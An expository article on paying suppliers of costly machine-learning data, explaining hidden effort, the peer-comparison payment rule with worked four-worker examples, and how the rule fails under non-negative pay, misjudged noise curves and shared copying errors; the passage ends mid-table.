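# Paying for Costly Data Collection: Incentives in Data Markets for Machine Learning

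## The buyer's problem: hidden effort and noisy data

In a data market for machine learning, people or firms supply data for pay to a buyer, who uses it to estimate something or to train or test a model. The data ranges from sensor readings and medical ratings to essays and programs that professionals write for AI companies. Producing accurate data usually takes time, attention or equipment. The buyer seldom receives a trustworthy record of the work behind the data, so a careless supplier may be paid as much as a careful one. Economists have long studied such problems in contract theory, which deals with pay tied to results. Computer scientists and statisticians have since worked out the case in which the result is a data point.

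A purchase by OpenAI shows how little information a buyer may have. SWE-bench tests whether language models can fix real faults in open-source software, and in 2024 OpenAI suspected that many of its tasks were unfair. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers separately scored each task from 0 to 3 on whether its description left out essential information, and again on whether its automatic tests would reject correct solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either question. The screening rejected 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

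OpenAI ended up with a table of scores, in which a 0 from a developer who ran the tests and read the surrounding code looks the same as a 0 from one who skimmed the description for a minute. As a precaution, OpenAI's own engineers carefully labelled 50 tasks, and applicants had to pass a test based on them. Passing showed that a developer could do the work, but not that they would keep doing it over an average load of about 55 tasks.

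OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, although three developers had passed each one in 2024. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set even if the other 362 have no serious flaws. The developers may have shirked, but some flaws may have become visible only once strong models kept failing, or the auditors may have applied a stricter standard. We cannot determine from the scores which of these explanations is correct.

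### The basic model

Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2018), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, put the problem in a form that much of the later theory shares. A buyer wants to learn an unknown function f. It sends a supplier a question x and gets back a report

y = f(x) + error,

where the error has mean zero and variance σ²(e). If x is a model's answer to a medical question, f(x) might be the score that a perfectly careful physician would give it. The letter e stands for effort: the costly work a supplier puts into the data, measured in money and unseen by the buyer. The function σ²(e) is the noise curve, and it falls as effort rises. Errors of different suppliers are independent.

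*Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* (2019) uses the same set-up and assumes that everyone knows the noise curve, but only the supplier knows the effort and therefore the actual variance of the report. So the buyer knows how accurate a day's careful work would be, but not whether the supplier did it.

Each supplier maximises expected pay minus the cost of effort. The buyer minimises the sum of its payments and its estimation error, which is the expected squared distance between its estimate and the truth. (Cai and colleagues put a weight on the payments, but a suitable choice of units makes the weight one.) A supplier can also walk away, so expected pay must at least cover the cost of effort. This is called the participation condition.

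Economists call this problem moral hazard, or hidden effort. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) explain that it arises because the buyer benefits from the result while the supplier bears the cost, and pay can depend only on the result. AI companies face much the same problem. In *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), the company is the buyer, the suppliers are people who judge which of two model answers is better, and the hidden choice is the quality of their judgements.

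### What a data point is worth

Suppose n suppliers answer the same question with independent errors of mean zero and variance σ², and the buyer averages their answers. The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. When this is squared, the products of different suppliers' errors are zero in expectation because the errors are independent. That leaves n terms of expected size σ² divided by n², or σ²/n, so the average of four reports has a quarter of the variance of one report. If every pair of errors instead has a positive correlation ρ, the variance of the average approaches ρσ² rather than zero as the buyer adds suppliers.

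Extra effort by one supplier has diminishing returns for much the same reason. If a worker takes e independent readings, each with variance 1 and a cost of one unit, their average has variance 1/e. The second reading reduces the variance by a half, and the third by only a sixth. Cai and colleagues assume more generally that the noise curve is decreasing and convex, partly because this gives a supplier a single best level of effort under the payments they design.

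Suppose four workers estimate the same number, each with error variance 1/e at effort e. If each worker's effort is 0.25, each report has variance 4, and the average of all four has variance 1. If the fourth worker's effort falls to 0.01, that worker's report has variance 100, and the plain average has variance (4 + 4 + 4 + 100)/16 = 7. The buyer would get a more accurate estimate by leaving out the fourth report, since the average of the other three has variance 4/3.

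The best way for the buyer to combine the reports is to weight each in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance, but this requires knowing which report is the careless one. The precisions of independent reports add up, so with these weights, including the careless report raises total precision from 0.75 to 0.76 and lowers the variance from 1.333 to 1.316. The buyer can't use these weights because it doesn't see the variance of each report. Hidden effort therefore gives the buyer worse data and also keeps it from knowing which data to trust.

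The 1/n formula does not carry over from averaging to training models, but noise still makes them less accurate. Several studies had reported that language models learn to reason about as well from wrong answers as from right ones in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that rewards a model when its answer matches a stored one. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset and found that at least 16% were correct. With those removed, accuracy on mathematics problems fell as the share of wrong answers rose, by 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all were. They also tested naturally occurring human errors, using a sample of 600 database questions with human-written answers, of which they had to correct 372. Models trained on the original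 sample were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

### The ideal cost, and two payments that miss it

If the buyer could dictate effort, how much should it ask for? With the four workers the sum looks like this:

| Effort per worker | Variance of each report | Error of the average | Total effort | Error plus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.125 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
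| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |

The minimum is 2, at an effort of 0.25 each. This is the ideal cost: the lowest possible sum of estimation error and effort, which the buyer reaches if it can dictate effort and pay exactly what the effort costs. No payment rule can do better. By the participation condition, payments must add up to at least the total effort, so error plus payments is never below error plus effort. (In the general problem the buyer also chooses which suppliers to hire and which questions to give them, and the ideal cost is the minimum over those choices too.)

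If the buyer pays each worker a flat fee of 0.25, the exact cost of the effort the buyer wants, the worker earns 0.25 − e, which is largest when e is as small as possible. If 0.01 is the least effort needed to hand in a report, the average has variance 25, and the buyer's total cost is 26 instead of 2. A higher fee would raise that cost without raising effort. Minimal effort is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for a worker whatever the others do. The model leaves out real workers' professional pride and their wish to be hired again, so this result is more a limiting case than a forecast. But the flat fee itself gives workers no reason to put in more effort.

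Suppose instead that the buyer deducts a sum proportional to the squared error (y − f(x))². The expected deduction is then proportional to σ²(e), which effort lowers, and with the right rate of deduction each worker would choose e = 0.25 without supervision. But the buyer has to know f(x) to compute the deduction, and a buyer who knew f(x) would not need the data. Sometimes the buyer learns the truth later or knows a few answers in advance, but for a lot of expert work neither is the case. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared work products by AI models and by humans in their own occupations. One comparison took over an hour, and there was no answer key to check the verdict against.

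Cai and colleagues point out that with only one supplier, the buyer can base pay only on that supplier's own report, so the supplier puts in the minimum effort. With two or more suppliers, the buyer can compare each one's report with the others' data. They propose a peer-comparison payment, which is a fixed sum minus a penalty proportional to the squared gap between a supplier's report and the estimate made from everyone else's data.

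When one supplier's pay depends on another's report, the suppliers are playing a game. The usual prediction is that they will reach an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no supplier gains by deviating alone. But a game can have several equilibria, and some may be bad for the buyer. Cai and colleagues therefore require that each supplier have a single dominant strategy, which rules out bad equilibria.

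### Hidden quality and invented data

So far we have assumed that the buyer knows the noise curve, but often it does not. Suppose that some workers have the curve 1/e and others 4/e, and that each worker knows their own curve but the buyer does not. The weaker worker needs four times the effort for the same variance. A contract that covers this worker's cost overpays the stronger one, who keeps the difference as rent (expected pay above the cost of effort), while a contract priced for the stronger worker drives the weaker one away. This problem of hidden quality, which economists call adverse selection, requires different tools, such as the auctions in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026), because the buyer must learn something about the supplier before it can set the right reward. Hidden effort and hidden quality can also occur together. *Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026) studies an expert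 who has a private hunch about the answer and then privately decides how hard to look for proof. Under some payments, the expert looks where a reward is likely, which may not be where the buyer would learn most.

The equation y = f(x) + error also assumes that the supplier looked at x and reported what they saw. But a supplier can make a number up, submit one measurement ten times, or pass the job to a chatbot. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple contractors lost their work improving OpenAI's models because they had used AI to do it. Individual AI-generated answers may be good, but if many contractors use the same model, their errors are likely to coincide. The reports then agree closely, but the average stops getting more accurate as n grows. A buyer who treats agreement as a sign of care would reward suppliers who didn't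 do the work themselves.

### Which training data fit the model

Physical measurements fit this problem best. Zou mentions Premise, a company that pays local contributors to collect geographical data, for example by visiting health facilities in Sierra Leone to record their locations. Each clinic has one true position, and a contributor who takes more care records it with less error.

Ratings fit fairly well, with two reservations. The first is that effort may not be what limits precision. In GDPval, two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and in HealthBench, a collection of medical questions for testing AI models, physicians who graded the same answer disagreed in 22.5% of cases. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) traced only 2.4% of the variation in grades to some physicians being consistently stricter than others. The grading criterion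 accounted for another 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% mixes slips with real differences of judgement about particular cases. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but explained only about 3% of the variation. When the question itself is unclear, noise levels off well above zero however much effort the rater makes, and rewriting the question may improve precision more than raising the wage. It is also doubtful that a single f(x) exists when competent physicians disagree about a case.

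The other reservation concerns the assumption that errors have mean zero. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified. Human engineers found 34.1% of the tasks broken, and AI agents under human supervision found 27.4% broken. At least one of these methods is biased, and more reviews of the same kind would not remove the bias.

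Yes-or-no labels require a small change to the model. If the correct label is 1, a mistake can only be too low, so the error cannot average zero. Theorists usually replace the variance with the probability of a wrong label. The main idea still holds, because effort makes a label more reliable and the buyer does not see the effort.

Essays, code and original problems only loosely fit a model in which data are noisy readings of a true value. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, contracts with mathematicians to write new problems for its FrontierMath test, there is no true problem against which to measure a submission's squared error. Code can be tested, but passing a test is closer to the verifiable evidence in Zou's model than to a noisy reading. Buyers of such work commonly pay other people to judge it. Professionals wrote GDPval's 1,320 tasks, and each task then went through an average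 of five human reviews. Those reviews are themselves ratings, and someone has to pay the reviewers to do them carefully.

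## Paying each supplier by closeness to the others' estimate

Cai and colleagues first presented the peer-comparison payment at the 2015 Conference on Learning Theory. They proved that it reduces the buyer's cost to the ideal level, even though the buyer never sees the suppliers' effort or learns the truth. The proof is short and consists mostly of expanding a square.

### Setting the payment

The buyer first decides which workers to hire, which question x_i to give each hired worker i, and how much effort e_i it wants from that worker. It chooses these together to minimize the sum of estimation error and total effort. It can do this before collecting any data because it knows every worker's noise curve and can calculate how accurate its estimate will be from the variances of the reports.

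The choice of workers matters even when everyone answers the same question. Suppose a fifth worker, with the noise curve 4/e, offers to join the four workers with the curve 1/e. If the buyer takes the plain average of all five reports, the best it can do is ask for effort of 0.2 from each of the four and 0.4 from the newcomer. The variance of the average and the total effort are then both 1.2, so the buyer's cost, which is their sum, is 2.4. With only the original four it is 2, so the buyer should turn the newcomer down.

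Next, the buyer promises each worker the payment

p_i = c_i − d_i · (y_i − f̂₋ᵢ(x_i))²,

where f̂₋ᵢ(x_i) is the estimate of the answer to question x_i that the buyer makes from everyone else's data. The penalty rate is

d_i = −1 / (2σ_i(e_i)σ_i′(e_i)).

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of the worker's error (the square root of the noise curve). Its slope, σ_i′, is negative, so d_i is positive. Since the slope of the variance is 2σ_iσ_i′, d_i is one divided by the rate at which the variance falls at the target effort. If the variance falls by 16 per unit of effort, d_i is 1/16, and a little extra effort reduces the worker's expected penalty by as much as it costs.

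The fixed sum is

c_i = e_i + d_i · (the expected squared gap when everyone puts in the target effort),

so it covers the effort and the penalty that even a careful worker should expect. The buyer commits to both constants before any work starts. The workers then choose their efforts and hand in their reports, and the buyer makes its estimate and pays.

### Why the target effort is dominant

The gap between a worker's report and the others' estimate is the sum of two errors: the worker's own, y_i − f(x_i), and the others', f(x_i) − f̂₋ᵢ(x_i). Squaring the sum gives

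(y_i − f̂₋ᵢ)² = (y_i − f)² + (f − f̂₋ᵢ)² + 2(y_i − f)(f − f̂₋ᵢ).

The first term has expectation σ_i²(e), the variance of the worker's own report at their chosen effort e. The last term has expectation zero, because the worker's error has mean zero and is independent of everyone else's. The middle term has expectation V, which depends on the other workers' questions and efforts and which worker i can't change.

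Expected pay minus effort is therefore

c_i − d_i·V − d_i·σ_i²(e) − e.

Only the last two terms depend on the worker's choice, so the worker picks the effort that minimises d_i·σ_i²(e) + e. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2d_i·σ_i(e)σ_i′(e) + 1 = 0, and the buyer chose d_i so that this holds at the target effort. By assumption σ_i is decreasing and convex, so σ_i² is strictly convex and the minimum is unique. V does not appear in the condition, so the target effort is a unique dominant strategy.

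When everyone puts in the target effort, the buyer can compute V, and the fixed sum makes each worker's expected pay equal to the cost of their effort. The participation condition therefore holds with equality, and workers earn no rent. They can still be compensated for their time, since the cost of effort can include what they would have earned elsewhere. Expected payments add up to the total cost of effort, so the buyer's cost is the ideal cost.

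Cai and colleagues relate this to an older result in contract theory. Under suitable conditions, an employer who sees exactly how much revenue a worker brings in can do as well as one who also sees the effort. The data buyer knows less than that employer, since it never observes how accurate its estimate turned out to be. It makes up for this by comparing several workers.

The proof assumes that a source influences its report only through its effort, as *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* states explicitly. Even without this assumption, a source would not profit from adding noise to a finished measurement. *Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings* (Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues, 2017) shows that this holds even when several buyers use the same payment rule, because the noise increases the expected penalty and the effort has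 already been made. But the model does not cover a source that skips the measurement and submits the number everyone would guess.

### The four workers again

In the four-worker example, the noise curve is 1/e and each worker's effort is 1/4 under the ideal plan. The slope of 1/e is −1/e², which is −16 at that effort, so d = 1/16. Each report has variance 4, and the average of the other three has variance 4/3, so the expected squared gap is 16/3. Multiplying by d gives an expected penalty of 1/3. The fixed sum is therefore c = 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12, and expected pay is 7/12 − 1/3 = 1/4, which equals the cost of the effort.

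If the other three stick to the plan, one worker has these options:

| Effort | Variance of own report | Expected penalty | Expected pay | Pay minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.333 | −0.750 | −0.800 |
| 0.125 | 8 | 0.583 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.208 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.146 | 0.438 | −0.563 |

The best response is 0.25. Working harder raises a supplier's pay by less than the extra effort costs. If all four suppliers choose 0.25, the buyer's estimation error is 1 and its expected payments are 1, for a total of 2.

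Now suppose that the other three put in only 0.01 each. Their average has variance 33.3 instead of 1.33, which adds 2 to the expected penalty in every row. The worker's best effort is still 0.25, but the worker now expects to lose 2 by taking part. As Cai and colleagues note, a worker can choose an effort without knowing anything about the others, but needs to know about them to decide whether to accept the contract. If just one of the four drops to 0.01, that worker expects to lose 5.76 and each of the others expects to lose about 0.67. Effort 0.25 is still the dominant choice for the others, so the one worker's mistake does not make their data less accurate.

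These are expected values. A single payment can be far from 1/4, or even negative. The model assumes that workers care only about the average payment, so they need no extra pay for this risk.

When the comparison uses plain averages, the buyer can include the worker's own report by adjusting the penalty rate. *Budget-Constrained Contract Design for Effort-Averse Sensors in Averaging Based Estimation* (Farokhi, Shames and Cantoni, 2015) studies such a rule for "lazy sensors", in which the penalty depends on the distance from the average of all reports, including the sensor's own. Effort is again a dominant strategy. With four workers, the gap between a report and the overall average is always three quarters of the gap between that report and the average of the other three, so a rate of 1/9 on the first gap squared gives the same payments as 1/16 on the second gap squared. A buyer who used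 1/16 with the overall average would get an effort of 3/16 from each worker instead of 1/4.

### Which estimators qualify

To set the fixed sum, the buyer must compute its expected error without knowing f. Cai and colleagues call an estimator well-behaved if its expected squared error depends only on the questions, the variances of the reports, and the distribution of the point where the buyer will eventually need a prediction (the test point).

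Linear regression, which fits a line or plane by minimising squared errors, is well-behaved. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the reports, and the weights depend only on the questions. If f is linear, the predictions are right on average, so the prediction error is the same weighted sum of the workers' errors and doesn't depend on f. Polynomial regression is linear regression on powers of x, and finite-dimensional kernel regression is linear regression on a finite list of functions of x, so the same argument covers both. The argument requires f to belong to the family the buyer fits. If the buyer fits a line to a curve, part of the error depends on the curve, which the buyer doesn't know.

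These three methods are also separable, which means that the expected error is the sum of each report's variance times a weight h_i. The weights depend on the questions and the distribution of the test point, but not on the variances. In an average of four reports, each weight is 1/16.

In regression, the weights can differ between workers. Suppose the four workers' reports are used to fit a straight line between −1 and 1, and the test point is drawn uniformly from that interval. If the buyer spaces the questions evenly, at −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, the two outer reports each have weight 0.13 and the two inner ones 0.07. With the noise curve 1/e, the best target effort is the square root of the weight, so the buyer asks for effort 0.36 from each outer worker and 0.26 from each inner one. The ideal cost is then 2.50. If the buyer instead puts two workers at each end, every weight is 1/12 and the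 ideal cost falls to 2.31.

At the ideal plan, a little more effort by any worker must reduce the buyer's error by exactly what the effort costs, or the buyer would want to change the plan. So h_i times the slope of the variance is −1, and h_i therefore equals d_i. The rule works because, with these weights, the penalty makes each worker bear the full loss that their own noise causes the buyer. Because h_i equals d_i, once the workers and questions are settled, the buyer can also find d_i from the questions alone and needs the noise curves only for the fixed sum.

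The theorem also requires that the estimator still give an answer when the buyer leaves out any one report. Two reports at different points determine a line, but removing one leaves no line to compare it with. Three reports at three different points are enough, and so are two at each end. With two at each end, however, the line fitted to the other three reports passes exactly through the one remaining report at the worker's own end, so the worker's pay depends on a single colleague's report.

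This condition does not apply if the buyer and the workers eventually observe the true value at the test point. The buyer can then add that value to the comparison data as a report with zero variance, so even a single worker's report can be compared with something.

#### Biased estimators

Most modern machine-learning models, such as neural networks, are not well-behaved in this sense, because their expected error depends on the function they are learning. Part of the proof still holds, because the others' estimate does not depend on worker i's report, whatever method the buyer uses. The expected squared gap therefore still splits into the worker's own variance and a term the worker can't affect, so the worker still has a dominant effort for a given penalty rate. But the buyer cannot work out which effort to aim for, or how large a fixed sum will persuade the worker to accept. It could offer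 a generous sum to be safe, but it would then be paying rent.

Cai and colleagues describe the same two difficulties for ridge regression, a version of linear regression that shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Shrinking makes predictions less sensitive to noise but biases them by an amount that depends on f. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the questions are fixed in advance, so the buyer decides only who answers each one and with how much effort. The bias is then the same under every plan, so the buyer can ignore it and minimise the rest of the error.

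They add a correction to the payments, equal to the squared difference between the ridge estimate and an unbiased estimate, both made from the other workers' data. For example, suppose the buyer in the four-worker example uses a crude form of shrinkage and halves every average. If the true number is f, the comparison value for each worker is too low by f/2 on average, so the expected squared gap contains an unknown f²/4. The squared difference between the halved average of the other three reports and their plain average has expectation f²/4 plus a quarter of the plain average's variance. If the buyer adds d times this squared difference to the payment, the f²/4 cancels and only known variances remain.

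Paying workers by the unbiased estimate and using ridge regression only for the final prediction seems simpler, but either approach requires an unbiased estimate to exist. Ordinary linear regression has no unique solution when a model has more coefficients than data points, which is a case where ridge regression is especially useful.

### Buying on a fixed budget

A buyer with a fixed budget can use the same payments but choose the plan that minimises error while keeping total effort within the budget, rather than the plan that minimises error plus effort. Since expected pay equals effort, expected payments also stay within the budget. Cai and colleagues also extend the method to objectives that give different workers' pay different weights, and to measures of error other than squared distance, as long as the buyer can compute the expected error without knowing f.

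If the budget in the four-worker example is 0.5 instead of 1, the target effort is 0.125 each and the estimation error doubles to 2. The penalty rate falls to 1/64 and the fixed sum to 7/24. But total payments stay within the budget only on average. If the four reports agreed exactly, nobody would pay a penalty, and the buyer would owe four times 7/24, or about 1.17, more than twice the budget. An organisation that can't overspend would have to keep a reserve or plan for less effort.

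Farokhi and colleagues study the reverse problem of finding the smallest budget that achieves a required accuracy. They show that the total payment under their rule equals the total effort, which is the least that the participation condition allows. However, their formula for the minimum budget mistakenly treats the variance of the average as equal to the variance of a single report, when it is smaller by a factor of n. For an estimation error of 1 from four workers with the curve 1/e, the printed formula gives a budget of 4, but the correct figure is 1. The mistake does not affect the argument that effort is dominant.

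### Computing the plan

Computing the payments is easy once the buyer has a plan, but finding the best plan can be very hard because it includes choosing the questions. Statisticians call this choice optimal experimental design, the problem of deciding where to take a limited number of measurements. The classical version leaves out effort and treats every measurement as equally noisy. One classical goal, called c-optimality, is to estimate one chosen combination of the coefficients as accurately as possible, such as the prediction at a particular test point. Cai and colleagues point out that this is a special case of the buyer's problem and is already NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems for which none is known.

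The problem is hard because measurements are indivisible. *Two complexity results on c-optimality in experimental design* (Černý and Hladík, 2012) also studies a relaxed version, in which a plan may put any fraction of the measurements at each point. This version is equivalent to linear programming, which computers solve quickly. But a solution that puts 37.5% of the measurements at one point would need one and a half of our four workers, and rounding such numbers well is the hard part.

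When there are many measurements, rounding adds less error. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Near-Optimal Discrete Optimization for Experimental Design*, give a fast algorithm for several design goals, including the average accuracy of predictions. For a model with p coefficients and at least 5p/ε² measurements, it finds a design whose error is at most 1 + 8ε times the minimum. Taken literally, this guarantee is weak, since for a model with ten coefficients, the buyer would need 320,000 measurements to be sure of coming within 10% of the minimum. But they did not try to make the constants small, and in their experiments the algorithm worked with as few as 1.2 measurements per coefficient. *Proportional Volume Sampling and Approximation Algorithms for A-Optimal Design* (2018) proves that minimizing the average variance of the coefficients is hard even to approximate when there are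 exactly as many measurements as coefficients. A buyer who pays by peer comparison never faces this case, because peer comparison needs at least one more measurement than there are coefficients.

These algorithms choose points but not effort levels. If all workers have the same noise curve and the buyer asks each for the same effort, the buyer can choose the points with one of these algorithms and then set the effort. In the example of the evenly spaced line, asking for equal effort would raise the cost only from 2.50 to 2.53.

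An approximate plan is good enough, because the buyer can set d_i and c_i for any target effort, not just the ideal one. Suppose the buyer in the four-worker example miscalculates and aims for an effort of 0.5 from each worker. It sets d = 1/4 and c = 7/6, the workers put in 0.5, and the buyer's cost is 2.5. In general, if a plan costs 10% more than the ideal, the buyer's cost is also 10% above the ideal, and the workers' incentives are as strong as before.

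#### Assigning fixed questions

Often the buyer already has its questions, such as a batch of medical images to rate, and only needs to decide who should answer which. Cai and colleagues show that, for separable estimators, this is minimum-cost bipartite matching, a standard problem with fast algorithms. For each pairing of a worker and a question, the buyer computes the smallest possible value of h·σ²(e) + e, where h is the question's weight and σ² is the worker's noise curve. It then finds the assignment with the lowest total. If there are more workers than questions, the buyer adds dummy questions that add zero to the total, and doesn't hire the workers assigned to them.

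Suppose two of the workers on the evenly spaced line have the noise curve 1/e and the other two have 4/e. The pairings cost:

| Worker's noise curve | Outer question (weight 0.13) | Inner question (weight 0.07) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/e | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 4/e | 1.44 | 1.06 |

The buyer should give the outer questions to the two stronger workers, which costs 3.56 in total, compared with 3.94 for the opposite assignment. One could guess this answer, since the stronger workers belong where their reports carry the most weight. Guessing is harder if one worker is better at low effort and another at high effort. With 20 workers and 20 questions, there are also about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible assignments, but a matching algorithm can find the best one without trying them all.

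### Comparison with the VCG mechanism

Cai and colleagues compare their result with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the best-known general method for getting people to state their private values truthfully. VCG picks the outcome with the highest total stated value and sets payments so that each participant's interest coincides with that total. In its simplest form it is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The peer-comparison payment also gives each worker a stake in the common result, but it has two advantages. First, it has no bad equilibria. In a VCG auction, truthful bidding is never worse than another bid but sometimes only as good, so there are also equilibria in which one bidder bids excessively and everyone else bids zero, as *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (2012) notes, and the winner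 may value the item very little. Second, approximation does no harm. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, show that VCG generally stops being truthful when an approximate algorithm replaces the exact one. In their example, a faulty algorithm sells an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. Alice values it at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million, so Alice does best to bid less than Bob, who then wants to bid less than Alice. Workers under peer comparison can't manipulate the plan in this way because the buyer already knows their noise curves, whereas VCG has the harder task of first getting participants to reveal what they know.

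## Where payment by comparison fails

The peer-comparison payment reaches the ideal cost only if the buyer has at least two suppliers with independent errors and knows their noise curves, and the suppliers are willing to pay the buyer whenever the penalty exceeds the fixed sum. Markets for training data often fail to meet these conditions, and the four-worker example shows what each failure costs.

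### One supplier and no outside check

Cai and colleagues point out that no payment can get more than the minimum effort from a supplier if the buyer has neither a second supplier nor the truth for comparison. The supplier knows the payment rule in advance, so they can work out which number earns the most and submit it without measuring anything. Asking the same question twice doesn't help, because the supplier can repeat the first answer.

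The basic model, however, assumes that suppliers report what they measured, and the argument needs another step for such suppliers. Suppose the buyer pays c − y²/16. The expected value of y² is f² + σ²(e), so this payment rewards effort even though the buyer doesn't know f. But it also costs the supplier f²/16. If the true number f is 100, that is 625, for work worth perhaps 0.25. The buyer can't choose a c that covers this without knowing roughly how large f is.

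Other formulas have the same problem. With normal errors, accuracy raises expected pay at every possible f only if the curve of expected pay against f bends downwards everywhere. Such a curve must fall without limit in at least one direction, so for some values of f the supplier would expect to lose money, which violates the participation condition. The buyer needs either a second supplier or some outside evidence about the truth.

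### Pay that cannot be negative

With four workers and normal errors, each worker's pay under the plan is 7/12 − Z²/3, where Z is a standard normal variable. The pay has a mean of 0.25, a standard deviation of about 0.47, and no lower limit. It is negative whenever Z is more than 1.32 away from zero, so about 19% of careful workers end up owing the buyer money. One in a hundred owes more than 1.6, over six times the average pay.

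Westenbroek and colleagues require only that pay be non-negative on average, and the rule meets that requirement. But a buyer who hires freelancers online can hardly collect money from them when a payment is negative. If the buyer waives these debts, average pay rises from 0.25 to 0.35 and the incentive shrinks. At the target effort, a small increase in effort then raises expected pay by only 37% of what the extra effort costs the worker, so workers do less.

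How little can the buyer spend if pay can never be negative? Let w(g) be any non-negative payment that depends on g, the gap between a worker's report and the average of the others. The gap has mean zero and variance s² = 1/e + V, where V is the variance of the others' average. More effort makes small gaps likelier and large gaps rarer. Per unit of extra effort, the probability density at g changes by the proportion

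(1 − g²/s²) / (2s²e²).

The worker will choose the target effort only if this change raises expected pay by exactly what the extra effort costs:

E[w(g) · (1 − g²/s²)] / (2s²e²) = 1.

Since w is never negative and the bracket is at most 1, the left side is at most E[w] / (2s²e²). Expected pay must therefore be at least 2s²e². In the example, s² is 16/3 and e is 1/4, so the bound is 2/3, which is 8/3 times the cost of the effort.

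The buyer can come close to this bound by paying a large prize for a tiny gap and nothing otherwise, such as a prize of about 19 for a gap smaller than 0.1. A careful worker would win that prize only about 3.5% of the time, so few people would take the job. A smoother bonus, shaped like the bell curve of the gap, never exceeds 1.9, but it costs the buyer an average of 4/3 per worker, twice the bound.

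Because effort has become more expensive, the buyer should ask for less of it. If each of the four workers puts in effort e, the error is 1/(4e) and the payments total at least 32e/3. The sum of the two is minimized when e is about 0.153, where it is about 3.27 instead of 2. Hiring more workers makes the comparison more accurate, but the sum stays above 2.83 even with a very large crowd. Exerting the intended effort is also no longer a dominant strategy. Under the narrow prize that elicits an effort of 0.25, a worker whose three colleagues each put in only 0.01 would do best to cut their own effort to about 0.04.

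There are cheaper solutions when the buyer asks the same worker more than one question. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) suggests collecting a deposit in advance. No finite deposit covers every possible normally distributed error, but one of about 1.63 would cover 99% of cases here. The buyer can also settle once for a whole batch of questions. If the gaps are independent across questions, the chance that a careful worker owes money overall falls to about 2% with 20 questions and below 0.1% with 50. The buyer could waive such rare debts at little cost.

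### Misjudged noise curves

Suppose the buyer thinks a worker's noise curve is 1/e when it is really k/e, but is right about the other three workers. The worker now minimises k/(16e) + e and so chooses an effort of √k/4. The expected penalty for the worker's own noise and the cost of the effort total √k/2. The fixed sum, less the part of the penalty that comes from the others' noise, is 7/12 − 1/12 = 1/2. The worker's expected profit is therefore (1 − √k)/2.

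| True noise curve | Effort chosen | Variance of report | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/e | 0.125 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1/e | 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 4/e | 0.5 | 8 | −0.5 |

Despite the mistake, each worker who stays chooses the effort the buyer would want from them, because the penalty rate of 1/16 still equals the harm that a unit of variance does to the buyer's average. But the mistake makes the fixed sum wrong, so the weaker worker leaves and the stronger one earns a rent of twice their effort.

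One departure can set off others. If the weaker worker leaves, the buyer can compare each remaining worker's report with only two others. The variance of the comparison rises from 4/3 to 2, and each remaining worker expects to lose about 0.04 unless the buyer raises the fixed sum. The buyer could keep everyone by adding 0.5 to all the fixed sums, but an ordinary worker would then receive about 0.72 for effort that costs 0.25. Workers also lose if the buyer misjudges the whole group. If all four have the curve 1.44/e, their typical error is 20% larger than the buyer assumed, and each expects to lose about 0.12.

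*Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence Functions* (2019) proposes an alternative that requires the buyer to know only an upper limit on the cost of effort, which is much easier to find than a complete noise curve. But if the buyer pays enough to cover that limit, suppliers with lower costs earn a rent. Auctions can reduce this rent.

### Shared errors and joint copying

Now suppose each worker can submit the same AI model's answer without effort, and the model's error has variance 9. If all four do so, every gap is zero and each receives the full fixed sum of 7/12. The buyer's average has variance 9 instead of 1, and the buyer's total cost is 11.3 instead of 2.

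This is consistent with the proof that the target effort is dominant, because the proof relies on independent errors. When expanding the squared gap, it drops the term containing the product of the worker's error and the others' error, which otherwise need not average zero. With a shared error of variance 9, this term averages −18 and cancels the 9 + 9 from the other two terms. The model also does not include copying among the worker's options.

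A lone copier does less well. Their expected squared gap is 9 + 4/3, which makes the penalty 31/48 and expected pay −1/16. An honest worker breaks even, so honest work by all four is an equilibrium. But so is copying by all four, and it takes only two copiers to upset the honest equilibrium:

| Other workers who copy | Profit from copying | Profit from honest effort of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
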